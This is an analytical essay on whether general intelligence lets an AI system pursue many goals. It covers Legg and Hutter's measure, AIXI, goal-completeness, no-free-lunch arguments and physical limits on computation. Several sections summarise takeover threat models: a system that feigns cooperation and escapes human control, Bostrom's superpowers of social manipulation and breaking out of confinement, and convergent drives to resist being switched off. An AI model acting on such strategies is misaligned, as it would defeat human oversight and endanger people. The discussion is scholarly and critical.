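# Whether General Intelligence Lets an AI System Achieve Many Different Goals, and the Limits Physics, Information and Society Set

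## The claim that intelligence achieves goals

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence is the ability to work effectively toward goals across many kinds of tasks and environments. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to the laws of physics. Many people who worry about such systems argue that a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal it was given or acquired, including goals that people would try hard to block. Critics answer that achieving a goal takes more than thinking. Much of the dispute is about separate claims that both sides tend to treat as one.

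### Intelligence as success at goals

The usual definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", from *Universal Intelligence* by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Legg and Hutter based their definition on what ten definitions by psychologists had in common: an individual who deals with an outside environment, has an objective there, and has to learn because the environment is not fully predictable.

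They also wrote the definition as a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ, step by step, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward plays the part of the goal, much as food does when someone trains an animal. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect. Its intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simple environments count for more, and an agent scores high only by doing well in many of them. No program can compute K in general, so any actual test has to approximate the formula.

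If intelligence is defined as success at goals, the claim that intelligence achieves goals is true by definition and tells us nothing about the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a narrower meaning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". With that meaning the claim can be false, because someone may predict and plan superbly and still fail. How often that happens is an empirical question. Writers still shift between meanings. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's best-known book, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension.

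### Breadth, headroom and reach

Anyone who holds that a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal is making at least three claims. The first is about breadth, or how many different goals a single system can work toward effectively. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who writes about AI risk, calls a system goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and steer effectively toward it. The second is about headroom, the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. The third is about reach, or how far superior thinking produces results in the world.

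Breadth can exist without headroom or reach. Suppose a bakery owner hires an assistant who can keep the books, design the menu, answer complaints and schedule the shifts. The assistant has breadth, but there is no headroom, because the staff already did each of these jobs about as well as anyone could. There is also no reach, because the owner files the assistant's memos unread.

A delivery driver's usual route is twice as long as it needs to be, so there is plenty of room for improvement. A route-planning program finds the short route, but it can do nothing else, and the driver ignores it.

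Flour is the opposite case. A small program places an order with the mill every night, and the mill delivers whatever the program orders, so any improvement in the program's reasoning would affect the next morning's delivery. The program's reach could hardly be better, but it gains the bakery nothing, because the owner's old rule of thumb already got the amount almost exactly right and the program only orders flour.

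### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the claim is *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay first describes the brain as three pounds of wet grey tissue, then goes back five million years, to predators with teeth and claws and prey with shells, horns and venom. Every weapon had a counter, and no species dominated the sea, land and sky at once. Human ancestors had none of this equipment. Their descendants walked on the Moon, though an observer five million years ago could have argued step by step that these ancestors would never achieve much, because cutting stone takes steel, which their bodies didn't produce, their fingers were far too big to handle DNA, and evolution would need millions of years to make them fly.

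Yudkowsky thinks people repeat the observer's mistake when they ask how an AI could do anything without a robot body, or where it would get money. Humans started without tools or money and made both. The essay also addresses breadth, crediting "one trick" with curing smallpox, building airplanes, cultivating wheat and taming fire. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short piece with the same title as his later book, makes the same case, that people dominate the Earth through their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth.

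The Moon landing is strong evidence for breadth, since brains that evolved on the savanna turned out to be good for orbital mechanics. The evidence for reach is weaker than it looks, because the landing took a very long time and a great many people. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one commenter points out that changes in human intelligence can't account for the enormous rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years. Accumulated culture has to explain most of it. Another replies that Stone Age humans had already spread over the planet in a way chimpanzees never did. Both seem right. Intelligence may be what lets a species start accumulating knowledge, which then makes achievements like the Moon landing possible. The objection loses some of its force for an AI system that has learned from human writing, because the system starts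 with knowledge that people have already accumulated.

Yudkowsky also lists promises that sound wrong when they all come from one source: a visit to Mars, a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), and cures for obesity, cancer and aging. These depend on the outside world to very different degrees. A proof consists only of reasoning, so a better idea can lead almost directly to the finished result, while a cure for aging also requires laboratory work and trials with many elderly volunteers.

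Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the claim more concrete with six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes what each would be good for:

- Intelligence amplification: raising the system's own intelligence.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning human support and escaping human control.
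- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or breaking out of confinement.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the rest.

A system has one of these superpowers only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization. A brilliant hacker facing equally brilliant defenders has no hacking superpower. Bostrom also expects one skill to lead to others, so a system good at AI research but bad with people could build itself social skills. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the same reading group, explains his terms for this, which use "reach" in a different sense from the one above. A system's "direct reach" covers the tasks that suit it as it stands, and its "indirect reach" covers what it could achieve through other systems.

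The list covers some of the hard parts only briefly. Research can produce the design of a weapon, but turning that design into a military force also requires mines and factories, and people may notice the effort.

### Why threat models need reach

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm would come about. In Bostrom's, researchers build an early system that helps improve itself. It eventually becomes the main force behind that improvement, and its abilities increase rapidly. It makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. From the escape onward, each step requires the system to turn good thinking into changes in the outside world, because otherwise it could make an excellent plan but not carry it out.

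Two better-known theses often appear alongside this claim, and readers can easily assume they include it. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

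One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such a system could be extremely intelligent and still have no other final goal. If the convergence thesis is true, it would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both would help it calculate pi, as they would help with nearly any goal. Whether it would get the computers depends on what it is able to do, which neither thesis addresses.

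Each of these ideas could be false while the others were true. If great intelligence always brought kindness, orthogonality would be false, and a system with enormous reach would be good news. If reach was poor, the pi calculator might try to acquire every computer on Earth and fail. Bostrom writes that agents are "likely" to pursue the convergent steps, which is different from completing them. His most dramatic case, a system that spreads through space collecting resources without end, assumes great reach, because the agent has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. He grants that agents without that technology, or in competition with others of similar power, may find that expansion isn't worth the effort.

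### Intelligence and power

Soon after the book came out, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to this step in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant, but Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence among people to a person among mice. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Mice do fine alongside elephants, even though elephants have far bigger brains.

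MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* is a fairly good reply to that review. Davis accused Bostrom of believing in "virtual omnipotence", which Bostrom never claimed. The argument doesn't depend on it either, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees while being far from all-powerful. Comparing elephants with mice is also a poor guide to machines, which could differ from people by much more than elephants differ from mice. A group of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than human scientists would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

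MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may matter more than how fast the AI thinks. This point belongs in the main text, because building the accelerator is a serial bottleneck, a step that must finish before the next can begin and that faster thinking does not shorten. Thinking a million times faster brings a millionfold gain only where thinking speed was the limit, and the 115 years in the example are years of thought, with no experiments.

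MIRI concedes that the link between intelligence and power becomes trivial if "intelligence" already means a kind of power. Critics therefore do better to distinguish the two. They use "power" to mean the ability to change the world, which depends on resources, access and other people as well as on intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rests much of its case on this distinction, which it describes as one between "capability and power" in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The distinction does not guarantee safety, since a mediocre system that controls the electricity grid has a great deal of power. Davis would leave the grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behavior engineers understand very well.

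### When there is little headroom

Other critics, including Heninger and Johnson (2023) in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans in nearly every domain. Heninger and Johnson find it reasonable up to a point, since it would be odd if humans happened to sit near the maximum, and AI already beats people at some tasks. The assumption also has an old idea behind it, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the future with certainty.

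Heninger and Johnson contrast the claim that intelligence achieves goals with the idea of a ceiling, the best performance possible at a task, however intelligent the system. In Legg and Hutter's notation, the ceiling in an environment μ is the highest score V(π, μ) that any agent π could get, and headroom is the ceiling minus the human score. Heninger and Johnson consider a system with unlimited memory and computing power because any task that is impossible for it is also impossible for weaker systems.

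An AI system can have little room to outperform people at a task because people already do it almost perfectly. A careful tic-tac-toe player never loses, so even the most intelligent machine can do no better than draw against them. There can also be little room because no one, however intelligent, can do the task well. Heninger and Johnson's main examples are chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time.

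When people do a task badly, it is hard to tell whether a machine could do much better or the task itself allows little improvement. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists are among those who perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. A machine with better records might therefore far outdo a parole officer, or the records might not contain enough information to predict what a prisoner will do in five years. Even experts who perform well may be far from the limit, since the list's good performers include chess masters, whom computers surpassed long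 ago. Sotala concludes that limits on prediction are real but don't show that humans are anywhere near them. That seems the right default for any task whose limit nobody has worked out.

Critics propose physical, computational, informational and social limits on what intelligence can achieve. Physical limits include the speed of light, the energy that computing takes, and the time concrete needs to set. Few defenders of the claim deny that such limits exist. According to *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the objection "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" in "We'd Lose", a chapter of that 2025 book. Computational limits arise when a problem has so many candidate solutions that no known method finds the best one quickly. Informational limits arise when several answers fit everything anyone has observed,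 and only a new observation can decide between them. Social limits come from the people whose money, labor or permission a plan requires. Those people can refuse, but they can also change their minds, notice what is going on, and get AI systems of their own.

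## How one system can work toward many different goals

Limits on achieving a goal matter only if a system can work toward that goal. A chess program can't help cure malaria, however fast its computer, because nobody can express that goal to it and none of its moves affect the disease. A system with breadth could accept both winning at chess and curing malaria as goals, and do useful work on both. One argument for expecting such systems is an analogy with the history of the computer.

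### From game circuits to general chips

Shapira's argument in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) starts from a result by the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. Most such machines do one job, such as adding numbers. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the job of any other if its tape starts with a description of that other machine, which we would now call a program. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory.

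Early video games did not use general-purpose chips. Breakout (1976), in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, ran on a circuit board that engineers had wired for that one game. Designers soon switched to general-purpose chips and wrote each game as a program. They did this even for games as simple as Breakout, which didn't need a Turing-complete chip because its rules amount to a ball moving in straight lines. Manufacturers then put general-purpose chips in household appliances. A microwave oven now contains a chip that could run any program, and a program that counts down the seconds. Shapira points out that an electric toothbrush has the same basic architecture as the guidance computer of the Apollo lander.

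Shapira expects AI to develop as computing did, with a goal-complete system in place of the chip and a goal in place of the program. Games, spreadsheets and kitchen timers all turned out to be information processing, so one machine that could process any information replaced their dedicated circuits. Shapira thinks most of our tools are likewise clumsy ways of steering the future toward outcomes somebody wants, so one machine that can steer toward any outcome should replace the narrow AI systems that each handle one kind of task. On this view, dismissing the risks of AI because of what current models can't do is like judging the potential of computers by a circuit board that could only play Breakout. Shapira wrote this in the GPT-4 era and saw that model as the biggest step so far toward goal-completeness, because people could ask it for almost anything in ordinary language and often got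 a satisfying answer.

Turing's theorem guarantees that a universal machine with the program for Breakout plays exactly Breakout, though perhaps more slowly than the wired board. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for AI, that one system could take any goal and pursue it as well as a system designed for that goal. The history of chips does show that people may choose a general machine even where a special-purpose one would do, provided that its generality adds little to the cost. For chips it adds very little, because a factory can make millions of identical ones and leave the differences to software.

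A computer engineer commenting on the post pointed to another assumption, that the parts are reliable. A chip in a microwave oven performs a great many unnecessary steps, which is harmless because each step almost never fails. If logic gates failed often, engineers would use as few as they could. The engineer thought AI was still far too unreliable to control an important product. The engineer also described a tankless water heater whose designer let a chip run the heating element but added a thermal fuse in case the chip failed with the heat on.

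Shapira replied that software can make a product more reliable, since it can monitor and correct itself, and that the designer would probably have wanted the fuse with a simpler circuit too. That may be true of water heaters, but for AI Shapira said only that he saw no reason to expect an unreliable component, which is the point in dispute. The engineer's objection also concerns only when people will hand over control, and a system may be able to work toward many goals long before anyone trusts it to control a boiler. Some special-purpose designs also survive. Bitcoin miners use chips that do nothing except mine, because at their scale a small gain in efficiency pays for the dedicated hardware.

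### A score for breadth

Unlike Shapira's definition, Legg and Hutter's formula, Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), measures breadth numerically. The agent π is a rule that gives the next action based on all past observations, rewards and actions. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the same history. The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because the goal is part of μ. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments, so an agent that does well across many environments can also work toward many goals.

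Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Before each toss of two coins, an agent guesses how many will land heads, and it earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, both land heads in 81% of tosses and exactly one does in 18%, so an agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two will earn far more than an agent that keeps guessing one. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so the expected total V(π, μ) always lies between 0 and 1. To meet this limit, the game's payments would have to shrink from round to round.

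The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favor the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Their weighting rewards agents that make the same kind of guess as people do here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the definition's wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

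The measure ranks Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment in an infinite sum, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in the others. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while the computer would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. They are unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is devoted to processing signals from human sense organs, and some learning algorithms might score nearly as well. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward".

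The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight 2^(−K(μ)). As observations come in, it shifts weight toward the environments that predicted them. This adapts Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of learning, to an agent that acts. For each action it could take, AIXI considers every future that might follow in every environment consistent with its observations, adds up the probability-weighted rewards, and picks the action with the highest total. AIXI defines the best a general agent could do, but no computer can run it, because no program can compute K. Even if one could, there would be far too many futures to consider.

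### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to contradict all this. It concerns methods that search for a high score by looking up options one at a time, never the same one twice. The sets of options and possible scores are finite, and every way of assigning scores to the options is equally likely. Averaged over all these assignments, every method does equally well, so none does better than blind search.

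To see why, suppose a searcher wants to find a 1 in one of two boxes. Each box holds either a 0 or a 1, so there are four possible worlds.

| Left box | Right box | Result of opening the left box first | Result of opening the right box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either order finds a 1 on the first try in two of the four worlds. Opening one box also gives no clue about the other. If the left box holds a 0, two worlds remain, and the right box holds a 1 in one of them. A more intelligent searcher therefore has no advantage here.

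A commenter on Shapira's post used the theorem to argue against goal-completeness. The commenter argued that a goal is a function that scores states of the world, so a generator of random actions should be "equally as bad as the superintelligence" when averaged over all possible goals. Most of the goals in that average are strange ones that specify a location for every atom in the universe, and the goals people care about are a tiny subset.

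Another commenter gave the usual reply that our world has structure, unlike a random draw from all possible worlds. In the example, suppose the world with a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right never occurs. Opening the left box first then succeeds in two of the three remaining worlds and opening the right box first in only one, so a searcher who has learned this regularity has an advantage. The objector wasn't persuaded, because the argument averages over goals, and physics doesn't restrict what somebody might want.

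The objector is right about that, but the argument has a simpler problem. The theorem is about a searcher who doesn't know what is in the boxes, whereas a goal-complete system receives the goal as its input. Imagine two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and a person who is equally likely to want either color. Averaged over both goals, a system that can read the request and identify the matching button has a success rate of 100%, while a system that presses at random has a success rate of 50%.

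No system can pursue most goals, because they are too long to write down. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A goal marks each of these states as acceptable or not, so writing down an arbitrary one takes about 2^300 bits, more than any machine could read. "Any goal" can therefore only mean any goal short enough for someone to state. Shapira made a similar point about computers, which we call universal even though most Turing machines would print enormous, nearly random strings that no device on Earth could produce.

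The theorem matters more when a system must learn from data, because a learner doesn't know the answer in advance. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of the tasks one expects to meet. The built-in assumptions that help a learner do well on some tasks make it do badly on others. That seems correct, so anyone who calls a system general should be ready to say over which tasks, though the range need not be small. One reply to the objector was that the argument proves too much. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, people presumably couldn't love elephants at one time and hate them at another without a major change in how they perceive elephants.

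### What "effectively" has to carry

The objector then turned to the requirement that a goal-complete system steer "effectively" toward its goal. An AI that takes random actions until it happens to reach its goal can accept any goal and, according to the objector, would eventually reach it, though it might not in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The objector argued that if this AI doesn't count as goal-complete, then the interesting part of the definition is the word "effectively", and the readiness to accept arbitrary goals adds little.

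Shapira agreed that a system that steers very slowly or weakly is a degenerate case, like a Turing machine that prints every possible output in turn. But he defended the term "goal-complete" as useful in practice, because he sees two separate clusters among the agents that exist or soon will. The first can work toward a very wide range of goals with reasonable power, and includes humans and probably AI within a few years. The second contains other animals and narrow programs. He counts humans as goal-complete because many of them can produce plans that do much better than chance for goals in all sorts of domains. A third participant still found the distinction fuzzy.

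The critics have the stronger argument about the definition. Goal-completeness has to come in degrees, because how fast and how well a system steers toward its goals is most of what anyone wants to know. Whether a machine can run every program, by contrast, is a yes-or-no question that doesn't depend on its speed. Existing agents may well fall into Shapira's clusters, but a new system could fall between them.

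### Scores that depend on the machine

Legg and Hutter's measure does come in degrees, but it needs weights, and the weights depend on a programming language. K(μ) is the length of a program, which has to be written in some language. If the language has a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. More precisely, the weights depend on which universal Turing machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But K is an exponent in the formula, so an imitation program of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Legg and Hutter admitted that a switch could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

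*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weighting can affect an agent's score. In one example, a single environment has 99.9% of the total weight. The agent's first action there leads either to "heaven", the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", no reward ever. Any agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. One can always choose the weights so that a version of AIXI defined for another machine takes the wrong first action and scores close to the minimum. With a suitable weighting, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

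Bad weights can also cripple AIXI, because it uses them as its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" under which any departure from some fixed routine very probably leads to hell. As long as the routine brings a modest reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the hell isn't there. The routine can be so poor that, in a game of predicting a string of bits, AIXI keeps getting only a third of them right, although random guessing would get half. A program that only makes predictions avoids this trap because it sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

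Leike and Hutter themselves call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural ones. One could require that a machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Making AIXI explore more would help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives this as the remedy. But according to Leike and Hutter, one agent that explores enough would have to try actions it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

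Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The total score is subjective because it depends on the choice of reference machine, but an agent's expected reward in a single environment, V(π, μ), does not depend on that choice. An agent that can play chess, keep accounts and design bridges can do so under any weighting. The result rules out a single objective ranking of agents by breadth, so comparing two systems requires saying which environments matter and how much.

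*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) argues that nobody can say how well a piece of software performs without knowing what interprets it, such as a chip, because the software affects its surroundings only through that interpreter. The same string of bits might play chess on one machine and do nothing on another. Bennett calls treating software as a mind with abilities of its own "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. Bennett instead describes thinking as part of the environment and derives an upper bound on intelligent behavior. No physical system can reach that bound, because any physical system can represent only a finite number of distinctions. Bennett expects AGI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have assumed.

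Bennett's conclusion about safety doesn't follow from the fact that software does nothing without hardware. Engineers write programs for chips they know, which fixes f₂. And a machine that falls short of an unattainable ideal may still be far ahead of people, whose brains are finite too. Bennett's remark about headroom is more convincing, that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving.

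### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025), released on December 15. He had already told an audience in Paris that human intelligence is "quite specialized" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). LeCun argued that people feel general only because they know only about the problems they can think of, and added that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, 2025). His favorite example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

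Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

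The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker half of Hassabis's answer. The chip in a microwave oven could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, but that doesn't make the oven intelligent. His argument therefore needs some version of Shapira's "effectively", and the 747 supplies it, because people actually designed one. LeCun is surely right that there are problems no human can imagine, but people who worry about AI, or hope for much from it, have goals in mind that someone can state. Chess is also an awkward example for him, since people built computers to do the deep search they couldn't do themselves.

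The answer also depends on how strictly we define "general". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that humans are paradigm cases of general intelligence and a pocket calculator isn't one, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. By that standard, being bad at chess is no evidence against generality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes a more radical position than LeCun's. It argues that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because building AGI would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. But evolution produced human brains without modeling anything, and developers train neural networks without first having a theory of the abilities that result.

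### The case for specialists

LeCun and three colleagues argue his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a direct response to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis. They doubt that brains are roughly Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that beats him easily is not particularly hard to write.

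The paper's main argument is that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those. Machine learning provides evidence for this. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity and pull its parameters in conflicting directions, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, achieved its large gains with an architecture and training designed for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also folds laundry would match it at predicting protein shapes.

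However, the paper allows that the combined system could match the specialist if it developed specialized parts of its own, as some large models already do when they route different inputs to different sets of parameters. This is a big exception, because a system with one part for proteins and another for laundry is still one system that can take either goal. The energy argument also treats tasks as unrelated, but arithmetic helps with both accounting and ballistics, and the paper grants that joint training can help when tasks share structure. A general system can also have a larger budget than a specialist because it can serve many more customers, which is how general chips came to beat dedicated circuits. Where a specialist is still better, a general system might use it, as a biologist uses AlphaFold.

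The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also at useful tasks that humans can't do. Progress would be measured by how quickly the system learns new skills. This is sensible, since breadth isn't very useful in a system that needs ten years of practice for each new goal. But a system that met this definition would be at least as broad as what most people mean by AGI, and it would worry Shapira just as much. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "general" and how to design such systems. Hassabis and LeCun are no closer to agreeing on how near such systems are, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. At Google's developer conference in 2026, Hassabis spoke of AGI as possible within five years, while LeCun still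 denied that current AI is intelligent.

### Uneven skill and unlucky choices

A system that can take up almost any goal may still be far better at some than at others. Someone who tries carpentry, tax law and the violin will probably not do equally well at all three, and AI systems that researchers tested on several simulated sciences got very uneven scores. Legg and Hutter's total doesn't show such differences, because a system can get a high sum while failing in a great many environments. Their set also includes an environment that never gives any reward, so every agent, even AIXI, scores zero there.

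A system that can achieve many different goals can still fail where success is possible. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time, and asks, "Yes or No?" If you answer yes, you get the note, and if you answer no, the questioner keeps it. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. Yes is still the most intelligent answer, given what the player has seen. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. AIXI would very probably say yes, since nothing in the first twelve rounds suggests that doing so is dangerous.

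## Physical limits on how much and how fast a machine can think

AIXI considers every possible future before it acts, as if thinking took no time or energy. Real machines need matter and electricity to think, and physics limits how much thinking a given amount of either can support. The most often discussed limits concern the heat from erasing information, the rate at which anything can change, the memory that fits in a given space, and the speed of light.

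### Heat from erasing information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it loses information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the minimum heat per erased bit is

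E = kT ln 2

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One joule could therefore pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary logic loses information all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which of three input pairs produced it.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, measured the heat released by erasing one bit, using a glass bead in water. A laser switched between two spots a thousandth of a millimeter apart, so fast that the bead could rest at either one. One spot stood for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until the bead could cross easily, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the 0 side, and turned the laser up again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Quick erasures released more heat than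 Landauer's minimum, but the average fell to that minimum as the erasures got slower. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes the principle as widely accepted, though some physicists still dispute it, particularly for quantum systems.

Landauer's minimum applies only to computing steps that lose information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in steps that lose no information. A computer built that way, called a reversible computer, could in principle recover almost all the energy it puts into each step.

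### Speed, memory and distance

A computer takes a step by changing from one physical state to a clearly different one. The physicists Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h/4E

to make such a change, where h is Planck's constant. In quantum mechanics a state is a combination of waves, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy, and the system reaches a distinct state only when the waves have drifted far enough out of step. With little energy they drift slowly. Flipping back and forth between two states can go on at a rate of 4E/h, and running through a long series of different states can go half as fast. One extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the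 total, because each one slows down in proportion.

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. He got there by imagining someone dropping an object into a black hole. If the object held more information than this, the drop could lower the total entropy of the universe. The energy includes the object's mass, so for one kilogram in a one-liter sphere the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

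According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether the bound always holds depends on how one defines size, energy and entropy. In one proposed counterexample, a sphere contains many nested metal shells and a single photon. Adding shells increases the number of places the photon could be, and so the information, while the photon's energy stays about the same. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, replied that the shells also have mass, which always raises the bound by more than enough to cover the added information. The dispute hardly matters for computer design, because the bound is too weak to be of practical use in limiting a planned computer memory, as Bekenstein (2014) concedes in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*.

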